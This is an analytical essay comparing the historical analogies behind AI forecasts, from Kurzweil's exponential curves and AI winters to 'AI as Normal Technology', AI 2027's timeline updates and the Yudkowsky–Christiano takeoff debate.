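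Kurzweil's history therefore has breaks in technique and continuity in measured performance. He attributed the continuity to feedback: engineers use better computers to design the next ones, and success attracts more money. He concluded that a sixth technology would arrive when chips reached their limits, and that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2023 and of the whole human race by about 2049. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his more famous dates, 2029 for an AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the "Singularity". He described the Singularity as a rupture in human history, but added that the curve would have no break and that growth would only look sudden to people who could no longer follow it.

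Extrapolating from past growth is weak because it assumes that a successor technology always arrives on time. Suppose three technologies level off at speeds of 10, 100 and 1,000, ten years apart. Together they show tenfold growth per decade, but that growth continues only if a fourth reaches 10,000 ten years later, which the first three don't guarantee. In passenger aircraft, jets replaced propellers and then no faster successor took over, so airliners today fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

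Theodore Modis goes further in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, arguing that all apparent exponentials are really S-curves. The two are hard to tell apart early on. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. They reach 32 and 31.5 after five years, and 4,096 and 983 after twelve. Someone with only the first five years of data could not tell which curve they were on. This is a good reason for doubt about any single technology, but it doesn't refute Kurzweil, who already accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and makes his claim about the whole series of technologies.

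Kurzweil's charts of major events are much weaker than his chart of computers. Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends just connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. One chart showed ever shorter gaps between great inventions, but stopped about 30 years before Kurzweil published it. When Kevin Drum extended the line in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), it implied a major invention roughly every week. Kevin Kelly adds on his blog, The Technium, that if a chart measures time back from the present and both axes are logarithmic, any exponential will seem to shoot upwards "just about now", whenever someone draws it.

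Computer hardware has lagged behind Kurzweil's dated forecasts. He estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion calculations a second and expected the fastest supercomputer to match that by 2010. It did so in 2013. His forecast for when $1,000 would buy the same speed missed by more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, or a little under $1,000 in 2001 prices, and performs about 83 trillion ordinary calculations a second. That is about 240 times too slow, or eight years behind if speed doubles every year. The card is several times faster at the less precise arithmetic that suits neural networks, but still falls well short.

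His predictions about what computers would do were more accurate. He wrote that they would be able to read and understand documents by the 2010s, which was only a few years early. AI came this far without the cheap hardware he predicted because companies bought far more chips, which suggests that price was the wrong thing to watch.

### Straight lines to 2027

More recent forecasters extend trends of a few years instead of a century. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. He said this forecast required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

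Aschenbrenner estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better methods contributed about another threefold gain. Together these make roughly a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. His headline figure was higher, at about 100,000-fold, which is comparable to the gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He described that earlier gain as taking models from the level of a preschooler to that of a clever high-school student, and reasoned that another one should produce something like an expert. He also expected companies to turn chatbots into agents that could use tools and work for longer.

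Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is more solid than his comparison of models with schoolchildren. A model can pass a difficult exam and still fail at something a child finds easy, so nobody can say how much computation it would take to move a model from a student's level to an expert's. He also acknowledged that companies were running out of internet text to train on and might need new methods.

So far his forecast has held up well. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is still far from all of the work, but his deadline is a year away.

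The AI Futures Project published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and researchers' work soon afterwards, and superintelligence follows within the year. Unusually for forecasters, the project has kept checking its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In mid-2025, for example, the best model scored 74.5% on a well-known programming test, compared with the predicted 85%. But OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

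During 2026, the project changed its forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Comparison with *AI 2027* | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of its pace | Daniel Kokotajlo: full coding automation in 2029 |
| April 2026 | – | Kokotajlo: full coding automation in mid-2028 |
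| August 2026 | 70–90% of its pace | Kokotajlo: an even chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI-driven speed-up five months ahead | All the forecasters: fully automated AI research probably in 2027 |

The November change came mainly from one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4%.

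"Five months ahead" and "65% of the pace" can't be compared directly, because the earlier comparison covered many measures and the later one covered only AI's effect on research. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, a much less dramatic result. A forecast that moves by more than a year after one uncertain estimate should have a wide margin of error.

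### Waiting for another winter

Herbert Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would soon be able to do every job in an organisation. The forecast was off by decades, and sceptics still use it as the standard warning against optimism about AI. But Simon distinguished what machines could do from what employers would do with them, and he expected economics to decide which jobs people kept.

Some writers see such failures as part of a cycle of booms and winters, and conclude that the present boom must end in the same way. The main weakness of this argument is that it rests on only one or two examples, since the slump after 1987 is well documented but the one in the 1970s is doubtful.

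*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which innovations spread through networks and produce chaotic booms and busts. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start soon lead to very different results, so even if the model is right, it is little help in predicting whether a bust will come in 2027 or 2037.

People who predicted when an AI downturn would come have mostly been wrong. In 1984 Drew McDermott described a worst case in which a collapse came within five years, and this partly came true. But in May 2018, two years before GPT-3, the machine vision researcher Filip Piekniewski published a blog post called "AI winter is well on its way". In August 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that the collapse of the generative AI bubble might be imminent, but in 2026 companies were still adding AI chips at an increasing rate.

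A financial crash remains possible, but it would not necessarily stop the technology. Many internet companies failed after the dot-com crash of 2000, yet internet use kept growing and Google grew rapidly. Anyone predicting an AI winter should therefore say whether they mean a fall in share prices, research funding or model performance.

Forecasts have also erred in the opposite direction from Simon's. When researchers released a test of competition mathematics in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and its creators thought that simply making models bigger would be an impractical way to raise the score. *Situational Awareness* recounts that the best score reached 50% within about a year, far above what professional forecasters had expected. Someone who had answered "not yet" to every bold claim since 1960 would have been right for a long time, but could not have used that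 record to predict when the answer would change.

### Electric motors and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world profoundly, but over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when the technology changes quickly.

These histories' main precedent for the pace of AI is electricity. In a factory in 1900, one large steam engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to machines packed closely around them. As Cal Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, owners at first just replaced the big engine with a big electric motor. The larger benefit came from giving every machine its own small motor, which let factories arrange machines to suit the work instead of the shafts. These small motors took decades to become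 common.

The economist Paul David studied the delay between electrification and productivity growth in 1990. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of his article, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They reached half about forty years after the electrical age began. Productivity growth then accelerated sharply in the 1920s.

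Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with programming. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds it into a code editor, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people have extremely personalised software. Faster progress at the first stage does not necessarily speed up the last. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* adds that in this account the early stages also need feedback from the later ones, whereas in *AI 2027* a laboratory can reach superintelligence largely on its own.

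Critics object that AI, unlike electricity, could help to deploy itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that advanced AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve its own deployment problems, while competition pushed companies to adopt it. It also notes that electricity spread slowly at first and still transformed the economy, so a slow start for AI would prove little about its eventual effect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* largely accepts the forecast of gradual change in the labour market, but argues that AI could still alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

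Narayanan and Kapoor answered several critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025. They said that better technical design cannot remove external obstacles such as regulation. Air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, though everyone can see the drawbacks. They also said that calling AI "normal" meant people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it was trivial or predictable.

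Both sides can find support in the adoption figures. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. Narayanan's slides say that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker. By 2025, many people had tried AI but few had reorganised their work around it.

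How fast AI spreads also depends on the job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. The electric motor therefore seems a better precedent for hospitals than for software companies. Earlier technologies also spread at different speeds. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports that computing raised productivity sooner than steam did.

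The guide is least convincing on AI research itself. It said in 2025 that the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, which looks too confident given METR's estimate of November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this. They also said that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. That makes sense for a theory of adoption, but it leaves fewer ways to test it. The best test would be whether a heavily regulated profession reorganises itself around AI in a few years instead of a few decades.

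### Sudden or gradual takeoff

AI "takeoff" is the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with many people's inventions building on each other over decades or centuries.

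Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later defended a faster but still gradual version. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so people would live through several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful.

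Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over whether history supports this. Yudkowsky's examples included the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The pile was almost the same an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, but near that point a small change has a very large effect. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 new ones, hardly any remain after 1,000 generations, whereas at 1.01 there are about 21,000 for every one at the start. Yudkowsky also pointed out that no earlier aeroplane flew nearly as well as the Wright brothers', and that AlphaGo contained little new technology but broke the trend in computer Go.

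Yudkowsky's most important case was human evolution. He thought chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product. He expected AI's usefulness to grow more steadily because companies do select for it. Yudkowsky replied that a small change to a chimpanzee's brain had still opened up a vast range of abilities, and that an AI designer could stumble on something similar.

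Christiano's argument is stronger for ordinary technology, where AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare. Human evolution is harder to use as evidence because it happened only once and both explanations fit it.

Yudkowsky agrees with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption. He observed that designing a vaccine already took only a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. He infers that the world economy may stay close to its usual growth until an AI becomes powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy, so there may be no warning. Narayanan and Kapoor instead conclude that there will be time to adapt.

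By December 2026, world output had not come close to doubling within four years, so Christiano's test remains open. A 1.7-times speed-up in one company's research looks more like the gradual feedback he expected than a jump. But Yudkowsky also expected some visible progress before the critical point, so this evidence favours Christiano only slightly.

### Forecasts that help to come true

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. Kurzweil treated Moore's law as one part of a general law of technological evolution, but he also quoted Randy Isaac of IBM, who thought Moore's law might be just "a set of industry expectations and goals".

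Ethan Mollick developed that second idea in "Establishing Moore's Law" (2006), arguing that chip makers helped to make the prediction true by treating it as a target. A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software from different companies, which must all start work years in advance. From the early 1990s until 2016, the industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of it would need to deliver and when. A company risked falling behind its rivals if it planned for slower progress, or having no suitable equipment if it planned for faster progress. *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017), by the historian Cyrus Mody, describes how the effort to keep up with the law influenced what scientists at American universities researched and how they organised their work.

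Part of the steady improvement of chips came from coordination, so a forecaster cannot assume that it will continue without a similar agreement, or that it will appear in industries that never had one. But coordination can't explain all of it. Kurzweil's curve begins decades before Moore made his prediction, and no roadmap could have kept transistors shrinking if physics had not allowed it.

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises about technology affect what people do. Harro van Lente, one of the founders of the field, described how a promise can become a requirement once enough people accept that a technology is coming. Researchers then have to work on it to win grants, and governments fear being left behind if they don't fund it. American funders behaved in much the same way in the 1980s, after Feigenbaum warned them about Japan's plans.

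AI forecasts could work in the same way. Aschenbrenner expected companies to build computing clusters costing $100 billion or more. An investor who believed his straight-line projections would have a reason to pay for one, which would help the trend continue. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues think fully automated research is so close that companies should pause or slow down. If companies listen, the forecast for 2027 will fail, but that would not show that the reasoning behind it was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction.

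### Does the choice of history change anything?

A government expecting sudden change would presumably act differently from one expecting slow adoption. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that policies designed for one pace may be wrong if the other occurs. It is harder to show that a particular history produced a forecast than to show that the forecast affects policy.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people different histories of AI and then compares their predictions. The nearest evidence comes from foreign policy. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students an invented international crisis, with incidental details that recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War version were more inclined to recommend intervention. It is therefore plausible that the histories people read affect their AI forecasts,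 but a result from students judging an imaginary crisis may not apply to officials or investors with years of experience and money at stake.

Evidence about funding and policy is mostly anecdotal. An interview published by O'Reilly includes the claim that investors who think of AI as normal technology will make different choices from those who expect a singularity, but it does not compare what the two groups bought. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell thinks "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase among legal scholars and policy specialists, but wide use of the phrase would not show that it had changed policy.

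People may also pick the history that suits a forecast they already hold. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries had been thinking along similar lines before they read the essay, which gave them "a coherent framework that backed up their intuitions". Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Some readers seem to have lowered their expectations before they found the comparison with electricity.

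An experiment could test whether histories shape people's expectations or people choose histories that match the expectations they already have. Suppose, in an invented example, that people who choose to read about steady growth expect human-level AI in 2032 on average, while those who choose to read about winters expect it in 2045. If researchers instead assign the histories at random and both groups answer 2038 on average, the histories had no effect, and the earlier gap arose because people with different expectations chose different histories. Researchers could include officials and investors as well as students, ask them to divide a budget as well as name a year, and repeat the questions some months later.

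The AI Futures Project's forecasts suggest what such an experiment might find among people who follow the subject closely. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the project's members changed their forecast dates mainly because of new measurements, while their knowledge of the history of computing stayed the same.
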